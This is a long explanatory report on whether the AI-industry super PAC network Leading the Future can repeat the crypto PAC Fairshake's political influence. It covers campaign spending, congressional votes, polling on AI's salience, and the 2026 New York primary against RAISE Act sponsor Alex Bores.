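# Can the Leading the Future super PAC do for AI what Fairshake did for crypto?

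## How Fairshake turned campaign money into influence over crypto policy

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry and campaigns against those who want to regulate it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and several other technology investors launched it in August 2025. They modeled it on Fairshake, a network the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections, which became known for making members of Congress afraid to oppose crypto. Whether the same approach can work for AI depends first on how well and why it worked for crypto.

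Both networks rely on the fact that a donor may give a candidate only a few thousand dollars but may spend unlimited sums on an election. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. It must report its donors. Most of its money goes on independent expenditures, which are ads and other messages that support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Making independent expenditures*, confirms that no limit applies to them. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may engage in politics within limits and need not publicly name most of its donors. The Cedar Innovation Foundation, a crypto 501(c)(4), ran ads against sceptical senators. It shares a spokesman with Fairshake but denies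 any formal connection, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks crypto money in politics.

Primaries matter so much because most House districts are safe seats, where one party is almost certain to win in November. A member in a safe seat can realistically lose only in their own party's primary. Turnout in primaries is low and the candidates usually all belong to the same party, so voters have less information to help them choose, and a few million dollars of advertising has more effect.

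### Money and method

Fairshake took in $260.1 million over 2023 and 2024, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025), compared with $87.2 million for the super PAC of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, and $20.1 million for the realtors' super PAC. Fairshake and its two affiliates made $133.0 million in independent expenditures: $40.7 million by Fairshake, $57.8 million by Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and $34.5 million by Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Fairshake supplied $54.6 million of the first $59.1 million that the pro-Republican affiliate received, as Citation Needed's *Defend American Jobs* shows, so adding up what the three committees raised would count the same dollars twice.

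Most of Fairshake's money came from a few donors. *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (Claypool, 2024), an analysis for the consumer group Public Citizen, traced the $202.9 million Fairshake had raised by August 2024. The crypto exchange Coinbase had given $45.5 million, the payments company Ripple $45 million, the trading firm Jump Crypto $15 million, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz $44 million. By then, crypto companies had supplied 48% of all corporate money in that year's federal elections. Other corporations mostly fund groups tied to one party, but Fairshake committed to neither, so members of both parties had to take it into account.

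Accounts differ on how Fairshake picked its opponents. Fairshake says it looks only at whether a candidate will help to pass industry-friendly laws. Insiders gave Semafor a less flattering account in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025). Fairshake's network spent in 65 congressional races, and AIPAC, its staff or its super PAC also spent in 61 of them. One person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations said it entered some races for the headline, because the result looked safe. A Fairshake spokesman dismissed the story, and the overlap alone proves little, since AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates. The timing is harder for Fairshake to explain. AIPAC's super PAC began its $9.87 million campaign against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York in mid-May 2024, and Fairshake joined a month later with $2.08 million. Fairshake also entered the race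 against Cori Bush of Missouri about eight weeks after AIPAC, with roughly a quarter of the money. Both candidates lost, so Fairshake could count both races as wins.

Claypool found no mention of crypto in the network's ads, including those against Bowman and a $3 million campaign for Jim Justice, the Republican governor of West Virginia, who was running for the Senate. Only about 7% of Americans held or used crypto in 2023, according to a Federal Reserve survey that Claypool cites, so attacking a candidate's record on it would have swayed almost no one. *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes an ad in which Fairshake called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that the method depended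 on crypto's low salience, meaning that the issue changed few people's votes. A lawmaker who stood firm against the industry could expect attacks on unrelated grounds and no reward from voters.

Fairshake spent much less on supporting its allies, at least at first. By June 2024 it had spent just over $122,000 each on Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, according to Fortune's *Coinbase donates 25 million to super PAC Fairshake days after Biden vetoes* (2024). Both had helped to draft and negotiate the industry's main bill. In August the network pledged $25 million for 18 House candidates, nine from each party. Claypool counted 36 wins in the 42 primaries where crypto super PACs had intervened. That rate is weak evidence that the spending swayed voters, because an established incumbent in a safe seat usually wins anyway. But the spending did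 earn goodwill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with political consultants, reports that even members with no serious opponent want the help, because they never quite believe their seats are safe.

For Fairshake's spending to influence other politicians, they had to hear about it. One supporter, Coinbase's former chief technology officer Balaji Srinivasan, posted that "Attacking crypto means risking your seat." Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, was more careful and probably more effective, because he left the targets open. In March 2024 he said that the network had not decided whether to support or oppose two vulnerable Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Jon Tester of Montana. One crypto advocate told Mueller that the aim was to build "mystique".

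Fairshake angered people in both parties by supporting candidates from each. Republicans complained of betrayal when it backed Democrats for the Senate in Arizona and Michigan. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that the Democratic donor Ron Conway, who had given $500,000, broke with the group over its first $12 million of ads in Ohio. A year later Conway was helping to fund Leading the Future.

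### Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown

Fairshake spent about $10 million against Porter, a Democratic representative from California, when she ran for an open Senate seat in 2024. She favoured strict financial regulation and was an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's best-known crypto sceptic. Mueller writes that Porter had taken no real position on the industry, although Astral Codex Ten calls her a crypto critic. The ads accused her of mistreating her congressional staff. An unnamed political operative later told the New Yorker that Porter was "a perfect choice" because attacking such a mild critic warned a broad range of other politicians.

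California puts all candidates in one primary, and the top two advance to the November election. Porter came third in March with about 15% of the vote, roughly 16 points behind Steve Garvey, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a fellow Democrat. Schiff entered the race with more money and was nationally known from Donald Trump's first impeachment, and AIPAC gave $5 million to a super PAC supporting him. His campaign also ran ads that raised Garvey's standing among Republicans, which helped keep Porter out of the top two. Fairshake's ads surely hurt her, but they are unlikely to explain a 16-point gap.

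Brown's defeat was closer and much more expensive. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee, through which crypto bills had to pass. Fairshake's Republican arm spent $40.13 million to help his challenger, Bernie Moreno, which was 30% of the network's independent expenditures in the cycle. Tim Scott, the Republican who now chairs the committee, has told an industry conference that crypto "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate." But Moreno won by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by about 11, so Brown ran well ahead of his party's presidential candidate. One would expect a Democrat to lose in Ohio that year with or without Fairshake. Republicans won 53 Senate seats, so Brown would have lost the chair even if he had been reelected.

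Research on campaigns gives some idea of what $40 million can do. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, on whether contact from real campaigns changed people's choice of candidate. The average effect in general elections was zero. Contact many months ahead shifted opinions, but the effect faded before election day. Most of the evidence is on mail, phone calls and visits, with less on television.

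Political scientists have estimated the effect of television ads by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a broadcast-market border, whose residents resemble each other but see different numbers of ads. Across elections from 2000 to 2018, a lead of 100 airings in the last two months added about 0.02 percentage points to a presidential candidate's vote share and 0.04 to 0.06 points to a Senate candidate's. That implies a cost of around $200 a vote in a Senate race. At that rate, $40 million would buy 200,000 votes, close to Moreno's margin, if the other side aired nothing in reply, but Democrats advertised heavily for Brown. In the same data, a swing from an extreme disadvantage in ads to an extreme advantage added about one point to a Senate candidate's vote share, and reversing the Ohio result would have taken nearly two. Fairshake may well have supplied part of Moreno's margin,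 but probably not all of it.

Kalla and Broockman did find meaningful persuasion in primaries, because voters there cannot choose by party. Bird and Peress, who studied presidential primaries from 2000 to 2016, found that ads raised the vote share of the candidate who ran them and that negative ads did more than positive ones. Porter therefore faced the more effective kind of ad, a negative one, in a primary, where ads work best, but she lost by far more than Brown did.

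This may not have mattered to members of Congress, because nobody could prove that Porter and Brown would have lost without Fairshake's spending. Few incumbents would want to test whether they could win against the same spending.

### What changed in Congress

The industry's main bill in 2024 was the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act, or FIT21, which would have moved most oversight of crypto from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The House passed it over the Biden administration's opposition, but it advanced no further. In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Trump signed it on July 18. Congress also took up the Clarity Act, a successor to FIT21, that year, but it stalled in the Senate.

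| Bill | Chamber and date | Vote | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21 | House, May 2024 | 279–136 | 208 | 71 |
| GENIUS Act | Senate, June 2025 | 68–30 | 50 | 18 |
| GENIUS Act | House, July 2025 | 308–122 | 206 | 102 |
| Clarity Act | House, July 2025 | 294–134 | 216 | 78 |

Republican votes for crypto bills are easy to explain. Schwartz (2024) noted in *Venture giant a16z ramps up political push with additional $25 million donation* that Republicans were already the friendlier party, and House Republicans had been moving crypto bills before Trump began supporting the industry in the spring of 2024. His support then made crypto a presidential priority. It also meant that a bill could become law, whereas Biden had vetoed a resolution overturning an SEC bulletin on crypto after it passed the Senate 60–38. Crypto donors courted Trump too, so his change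 of position was not wholly separate from the industry's money, but it was not a case of a lawmaker fearing a super PAC.

If fear of Fairshake changed votes, the effect should show up among Democrats, who had no reason to follow Trump. A large number of them, 71, voted for FIT21 despite President Biden's opposition, two months after Porter's defeat. But the Clarity Act, the closest thing to a repeat of that vote, drew only seven more Democratic votes, even though Fairshake had by then helped to unseat the party's senior figure on banking. The GENIUS Act drew 102 Democratic votes, probably in part because its subject was narrower.

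*Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether crypto money was linked to how 212 House Democrats voted on the GENIUS Act. The model included each member's ideology, the district's income and Hispanic population, and all the crypto money behind the member over three election cycles, including super PAC ads. Each extra $1,000 was associated with 0.2% higher odds of a yes vote. For a member otherwise at even odds, $100,000 would correspond to a probability of about 55%. Four-fifths of House Democrats had received less than that, and more than a fifth had received nothing. Conservative Democrats and those from richer districts were also more likely to vote yes. On the Clarity Act, the link with money was half as large and of borderline statistical significance.

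This correlation could easily run the other way, since Fairshake set out to reward people who already agreed with it. A bigger problem is that the study measures money received, but the threat of spending can sway a member without any money being spent. A Democrat who voted yes to avoid an attack, and so was left alone, appears in the data as someone who received no crypto money. Ferguson and colleagues also found that a member's margin of victory made no difference to the vote. That doesn't rule out fear of an attack, because a comfortable margin in November doesn't protect a member in a primary.

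Individual cases are better evidence, though there are few of them, and Tester's is the clearest. Fairshake said it would spend in Montana but not which side it would support. Tester, until then a sceptic, voted for a pro-crypto measure in May 2024. By late August, when Claypool wrote, the network had announced its campaign against Brown but no further plans for Montana. This is what one would expect if the strategy worked, but Tester also had good reason to break with Biden where he could, as a Democrat seeking re-election in a state Trump had won in 2020.

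## The 2025 argument over whether the strategy would work for AI

Andreessen Horowitz and its partners announced Leading the Future on August 25, 2025, five weeks after Trump signed the crypto industry's first major law. Their launch statement, in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists as supporters the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. They planned federal and state super PACs to run ads in primaries and general elections, and 501(c)(4) nonprofits to develop policy, score legislators and answer critics. They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

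Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run the network. Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, previously worked for the New York Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with many Republican clients, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*.

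They also copied Fairshake's division by party. Think Big works on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones, while the nonprofit Build American AI campaigns on policy. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces several of the staff to Targeted Victory, including Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. A vice president at the firm ran Stand With Crypto, which scored candidates on their support for crypto. Build American AI has a candidate questionnaire that could serve the same purpose. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had also directed much of Coinbase's political work, and he took part in early conversations about shaping AI policy in the industry's favour.

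Build American AI planned a multimillion-dollar ad campaign on AI policy itself, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), whereas Fairshake's ads had avoided crypto.

### One national rulebook

Leading the Future says it wants Congress, not fifty state legislatures, to regulate AI. At the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt warned of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation." A spokesman, Jesse Hunt, later called for a "clear, consistent national framework" to help the United States stay ahead of China, as quoted in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. A company usually offers the same AI model in every state, so it would have to comply with every state's laws, and the strictest could in effect apply nationwide.

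The strength of this argument depends on what the national rules would contain. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported the moratorium, which included no national rules to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the moratorium, and a second attempt failed later that year. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That may be unfair to some of the network's allies, but preempting state laws without adding federal rules would leave developers with very little regulation.

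### Money announced and money received

The "more than $100 million" in the launch statement was money donors had committed. In January 2026 the network said it had raised $125 million and had $70 million left. The lead super PAC's receipts were much lower.

| Date | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $100 million | Commitments, as announced by the founders |
| To December 31, 2025 | $125 million | Money raised by the whole network, by its own account |
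| To December 31, 2025 | $50.3 million | The lead super PAC's receipts, as filed with the FEC |
| April 2026 | over $140 million | Money raised by the whole network, by its own account |
| To March 31, 2026 | $75.5 million | The lead super PAC's receipts, as filed with the FEC |

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) itemises the $50.3 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million in August, credited equally to its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the Brockmans gave $25 million in September. Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the three committees' combined cash at $49.6 million, about $20 million less than the network claimed.

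Nonprofits don't report to the FEC the way super PACs do, so Build American AI may hold the missing money. Some of it may also have been pledges that donors had yet to pay. The lead super PAC probably didn't give Build American AI much of it. NOTUS reported a $5 million transfer to the nonprofit, but the super PAC paid out only $11.0 million in 2025, and $10 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission, leaving about $1 million for everything else.

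Few companies gave money, although the founders described themselves as a coalition of leading AI companies. By the end of March 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had given the lead super PAC $50 million and the Brockmans had given $25 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Together, these contributions made up 99% of its receipts. Fairshake had raised money from several large companies as well as Andreessen Horowitz.

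### The case that donors would win

Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, set out the most explicit case that the strategy would work. He made it in a Twitter thread soon after the launch, and a user named Algon reposted it on the forum LessWrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If many people will change their vote over an issue, as with immigration or abortion, politicians follow the voters, even when that irritates donors.
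2. If few people will, and organised donors care a great deal, politicians do better to follow the donors. The donors can pay for ads on subjects that do move votes, such as inflation or healthcare.
3. In 2025 few people would change their vote over AI, and wealthy AI investors cared a great deal.
4. So most politicians would avoid regulating AI against the industry's wishes.

On this view, most people's support for AI regulation in polls makes no difference as long as they vote on other issues. A few politicians brave enough to support regulation would not be enough to pass a bill either, because party leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and they want donors' money for close races. Eth expected some limited bargaining but thought the industry might gain "a veto on almost all AI legislation." He had heard that politicians were already asking consultants how to be "pro-AI."

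Eth overstated the precedent when he wrote that there were basically no anti-crypto members of Congress left, since 134 House members had voted against the Clarity Act in July 2025. Leading the Future was founded largely to prevent states from passing their own AI laws. To get Congress to preempt those laws, it would need a majority, just as the crypto industry did to pass its bills. Blocking federal regulation is easier because Congress only has to do nothing, but that would leave the states free to legislate.

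Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, came to much the same conclusion by asking why there is so little money in politics. Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion on almonds that year. When so little is spent, one or two billionaires can have a large effect. Alexander expected Leading the Future to destroy candidates who supported AI regulation, with ads that didn't mention AI. He put its starting fund at $200 million, twice what the founders had announced.

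Alexander's remedy also relied on political influence being cheap. A donor can give a candidate at most about $7,000, and candidates prefer this money to super PAC ads because they decide how to spend it. AIPAC is strong partly because it has many committed supporters who can afford to give the maximum. He suggested that people worried about AI could do the same, especially members of the effective altruism movement, who often give a tenth of their income to charity. If a thousand of them gave $7,000 each, candidates would have $7 million.

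That could not protect every lawmaker a $100 million fund might attack. But the fund's power comes from a few well-publicised defeats, so protecting its first targets might be enough to weaken the threat. Alexander urged readers to give to Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, on the day Bores entered the race for Congress.

Shakeel Hashim's warning in Transformer, published the week of the launch, focused more on the industry's conduct. He predicted that the network would use its claims about China and innovation to oppose any AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz had already led what Hashim called a misleading campaign against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A former Airbnb colleague of Lehane's had described the aim of his political work there as "intimidation." Hashim expected the next fights in California and New York, where legislators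 were writing AI rules that Congress had not written.

### Doubts about what money can buy

One reader of Algon's post asked why other industries hadn't spent $100 million if that sum bought so much influence, and thought studies showed that campaign spending matters surprisingly little. Another replied that Fairshake's success must then have come from skill or connections, which was a reason to worry about Leading the Future because it had hired some of the same people. A later commenter thought Leading the Future was less skilled and therefore less worrying.

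Research on campaign ads partly supports the sceptics, but deterrence only requires lawmakers to fear an attack. If Eth was right about the calls to consultants, some lawmakers feared one before Leading the Future had run any ads.

A third reader guessed that no amount of money could keep legislators from regulating AI, because it would "eventually get too scary not to." This objection is stronger because it is consistent with Eth's reasoning about donors and challenges the assumption that AI will stay a minor issue for voters. Even so, the industry could block legislation for years before the public became frightened enough.

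### An opposing fund

Eth changed his forecast within months. In November 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First, a network to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that Carson leads the network's Democratic super PAC and Stewart its Republican one. It also notes that critics suspect the policies would benefit Anthropic, the network's main funder.

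Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, gave six reasons why this fund could cancel the industry's threat even if it was smaller:

- The first dollars in a race do the most good, because they make a candidate known. A fund half the size therefore has more than half the effect.
- The public wants more regulation. When donors stand on both sides, a politician can side with the voters and still have money behind them.
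- Most politicians probably sympathise with regulation anyway, and many are tired of big technology companies.
- A public fight between two rich networks makes AI more salient, which gives voters' opinions more weight.
- Leading the Future has more to fight about, including data centers and energy, so it must spread its money more thinly.
- Politicians already knew that AI companies could spend heavily. A serious opponent was more of a surprise, so it should change their calculations more.

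The first reason is well grounded. The fourth matters most because it contradicts the premise of his earlier argument. The third and sixth are guesses about what politicians think.

A hypothetical example shows how a smaller fund could matter. A House member in a safe seat is deciding whether to vote for an AI safety bill. If she opposes it, she will lose 500 votes in her next primary from people who care enough about AI to switch. If she supports it, there is a one-in-four chance of hostile ads that would lose her 3,000 votes, an expected loss of 750. She can therefore expect to lose fewer votes by opposing the bill, even if most of her voters like it.

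Now suppose a friendly super PAC promises to respond to any attack, and its ads would win back 2,000 of the 3,000 votes. The expected loss from supporting the bill falls to 250, so she does better to support it. The friendly fund doesn't need to match the hostile one, and it won't have to spend anything if no attack comes. Even without friendly money, she should support the bill if 1,000 people would switch over AI instead of 500.

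Real politicians consider more than the average number of votes they would lose. If a candidate expects to win by 2,500 votes, losing 3,000 would end her career, but losing 1,000 would not. A small chance of attack is therefore more frightening, and a promise of help more valuable, than the average loss suggests.

Public First's nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but not all of it could go to elections. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, but restricted both gifts to public education and policy work and barred their use to influence any election (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

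Eth had expected Public First to be the smaller spender, but by late June it and its allies were ahead. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that groups favouring safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and pro-industry groups $22 million. Much of this money went into Bores's race, so a lawmaker elsewhere could not count on the same help.

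### How much voters cared about AI

In June 2026 Piper argued that the strategy was failing because AI, unlike crypto, was becoming something Americans cared about intensely. She called Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance," made by many of the people building the technology. Carson had made a similar point to NOTUS in January, saying that everyone has a view on AI and that the industry could not rely on a complacent public. Piper based her judgment on the campaign alone, because she published it the day before the New York primary, which Bores lost to another supporter of AI regulation.

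Polls from early 2026 support her on what voters think of AI, but not on how important the issue is to them. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The same month, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the past year. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters. He has an interest in saying so, but the ranking supports his view.

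Answers also depended on what was asked. Blue Rose found that 44% of respondents were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. Respondents agreed more about job losses, with 79% concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers.

Blue Rose works for Democrats, and the think tank ITIF dismissed its report as a party messaging document in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). That is a good reason to be cautious about the wording on jobs and corporate profits. It is less of a reason to doubt that AI ranked 29th among issues, since a firm looking for a winning Democratic message on AI had little to gain from ranking it so low.

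ITIF objected most to the part of the report that comes closest to testing salience. Blue Rose showed survey respondents more than a thousand political videos and measured how much each raised support for Democrats. Populist messages about AI did better than those on other topics. This suggests that AI can move votes when a campaign makes it about jobs and who profits. But Blue Rose measured support just after respondents watched a video, and such effects often fade before election day.

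Changing people's views may not get them to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages shifted policy preferences in the expected direction but made people less willing to mobilise politically. If that holds in American elections, politicians have less to gain from campaigning on AI than they might expect from its poll numbers.

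Later surveys suggest that concern kept growing. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, by Public First, a British firm unconnected to the American network of the same name. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. However, that figure combines all 15 countries, and the question was about future concerns.

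*Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026) reports that economic issues still came first for voters in the NBC exit polls for the November 2026 midterms. But AI can affect votes if people blame it for lost jobs or higher electricity bills. The clearest opposition was to data centers, which large majorities did not want built in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A voter can feel strongly about data centers without caring much about safety rules for AI developers, the issue that had made Bores a target.

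## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat who has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and spent nearly a decade in the technology industry, partly at Palantir, a data company that works for defense, intelligence and immigration agencies. In 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after more than thirty years in the House, in New York's 12th District. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026 would in effect choose its next representative.

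### What the RAISE Act required

Bores became a target by sponsoring the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with state Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, the largest AI models. They had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and report serious incidents to the state, and they could not release a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human.

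Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. She had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, a weaker California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists had pressed for the two states' laws to match. The sponsors won back some provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

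| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban; developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
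| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The ban on release was the strongest part of the bill. Under the final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its safety plan, but the developer writes the plan. The revenue threshold also exempts young companies that have raised billions of dollars but sell little. In return, New York gained an office to oversee frontier developers, which California lacks. Bores said the result showed that California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety."

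The industry won these concessions by lobbying the governor. The law was settled three months before the primary, so beating Bores could no longer change it, only keep him out of Congress and warn other legislators.

### From AI regulation to Palantir

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores out of the House, citing the RAISE Act. It also promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians across the country who backed similar legislation, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Bores was a convenient first target because he was one of the best-known state legislators working on AI safety, and he was running for an open seat in a crowded field, as Katie Porter had been when Fairshake attacked her.

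Bores replied that if the donors feared regulation by someone who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves," Common Dreams reported. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, congratulated him the same day on being chosen as a target.

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, ran its first ad against Bores in December. Unlike Fairshake's ads, it attacked him on the industry's own issue, his support for AI regulation. Democratic primary voters in Manhattan were unlikely to be swayed by the argument that a candidate had been too hard on AI companies. In January the network switched to an ad on a different subject. City & State (2026), a magazine on New York politics, reported that the first ad cost nearly $120,000 and the second $326,000.

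The new ad was about Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose operations in New York had angered the left. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said (Wright, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*). The ad also accused Bores of earning hundreds of thousands of dollars from building and selling that technology. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims "false and defamatory," but the group kept spending. Bores says he left Palantir during Trump's first term because of its immigration work (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's own backers, co-founded Palantir.

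Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. His team told supporters that the network had pledged $10 million to stop him, and he told NOTUS that for its donors even $100 million was just a venture capital investment, "because their returns could be trillions." In February he published a federal AI plan that proposed independent safety tests for powerful models and an "AI dividend" paid for by a tax on large AI companies, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote an article presenting the race as a test of whether the public would get any say in AI's development.

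Bores also had support that had little to do with the attacks. The Nation (2026) describes a fairly conventional progressive campaign with strong union backing, including from the state AFL-CIO. The RAISE Act had already made him nationally known, and *Time* had put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Public First, the rival network, entered the race in support of Bores. By early March it had spent $602,208, compared with $1.95 million from Leading the Future.

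### The March polls

Both networks gave polls to the newsletter Transformer in March, and the polls showed different candidates in the lead. The candidates included Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman from the Upper West Side, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* also included figures from Conway's campaign. The last column of the table gives the vote shares on election night.

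| Candidate | Public First's poll | Leading the Future's poll | Conway campaign's poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasher | 19% | 6% | not given | 39% |
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 11% | 35% |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 25% | 11% |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | not given | 6% |

A group that commissions polls can withhold the ones it dislikes. It also decides who counts as a likely voter, how hard to press undecided voters, and what respondents hear before they choose. Both networks had reasons to want particular results. Public First needed donors and politicians to believe that Bores could survive the attacks, and its co-founder, Brad Carson, cited the poll as proof that the attacks had failed. Leading the Future needed people to believe that its ads worked.

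The two polls differ less than they seem to. The four candidates together had 70% in Public First's poll and 53% in Leading the Future's. Among respondents who picked one of the four, Bores had 29% in the first poll and 21% in the second, so part of the gap comes from how many respondents had not settled on a leading candidate. The Conway poll gives some support to the lower figure, although it came from another rival. A single poll cannot show whether ads have changed voters' preferences, because that requires at least one poll before the ads and one after.

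Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, already had Lasher well ahead.

### The result and what it cost

Lasher won by about four percentage points, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported on election night with nearly all votes counted. He had strong local support. Nadler endorsed him in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026), and so did Hochul, for whom he had once worked. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. That money must have gone through an outside group, because it exceeds the legal limit on contributions to a candidate.

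Press reports, which counted different groups on different dates, put the AI money spent for Bores at between $10 million and $19 million. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) gives the highest total.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $1.95 million | $0.6 million, Public First's network only | Transformer |
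| June 17 | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, groups with some Anthropic funding | Brown and colleagues |
| Week of the primary | $8 million | Over $18 million, about $12 million of it from Public First's network | Politico |
| July 17 | $8.2 million | Over $19 million, all groups favouring safeguards | Fearn |

Two other sources explain most of the difference between $12 million and $18 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged $3.5 million, and a super PAC called Dream NYC spent about $2.48 million. Adding these to Public First's $12 million gives almost exactly $18 million, but Larsen's figure is a pledge, and the sum would count money twice if he paid through Dream NYC. Larsen also co-founded Ripple, one of the biggest donors to Fairshake, so crypto money helped to defend Bores against a network modelled on Fairshake.

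Anthropic had barred Public First's nonprofit from using the company's large gifts in elections. If the nonprofit kept to those terms, other donors paid for the pro-Bores ads, though news reports often describe the spending as Anthropic's.

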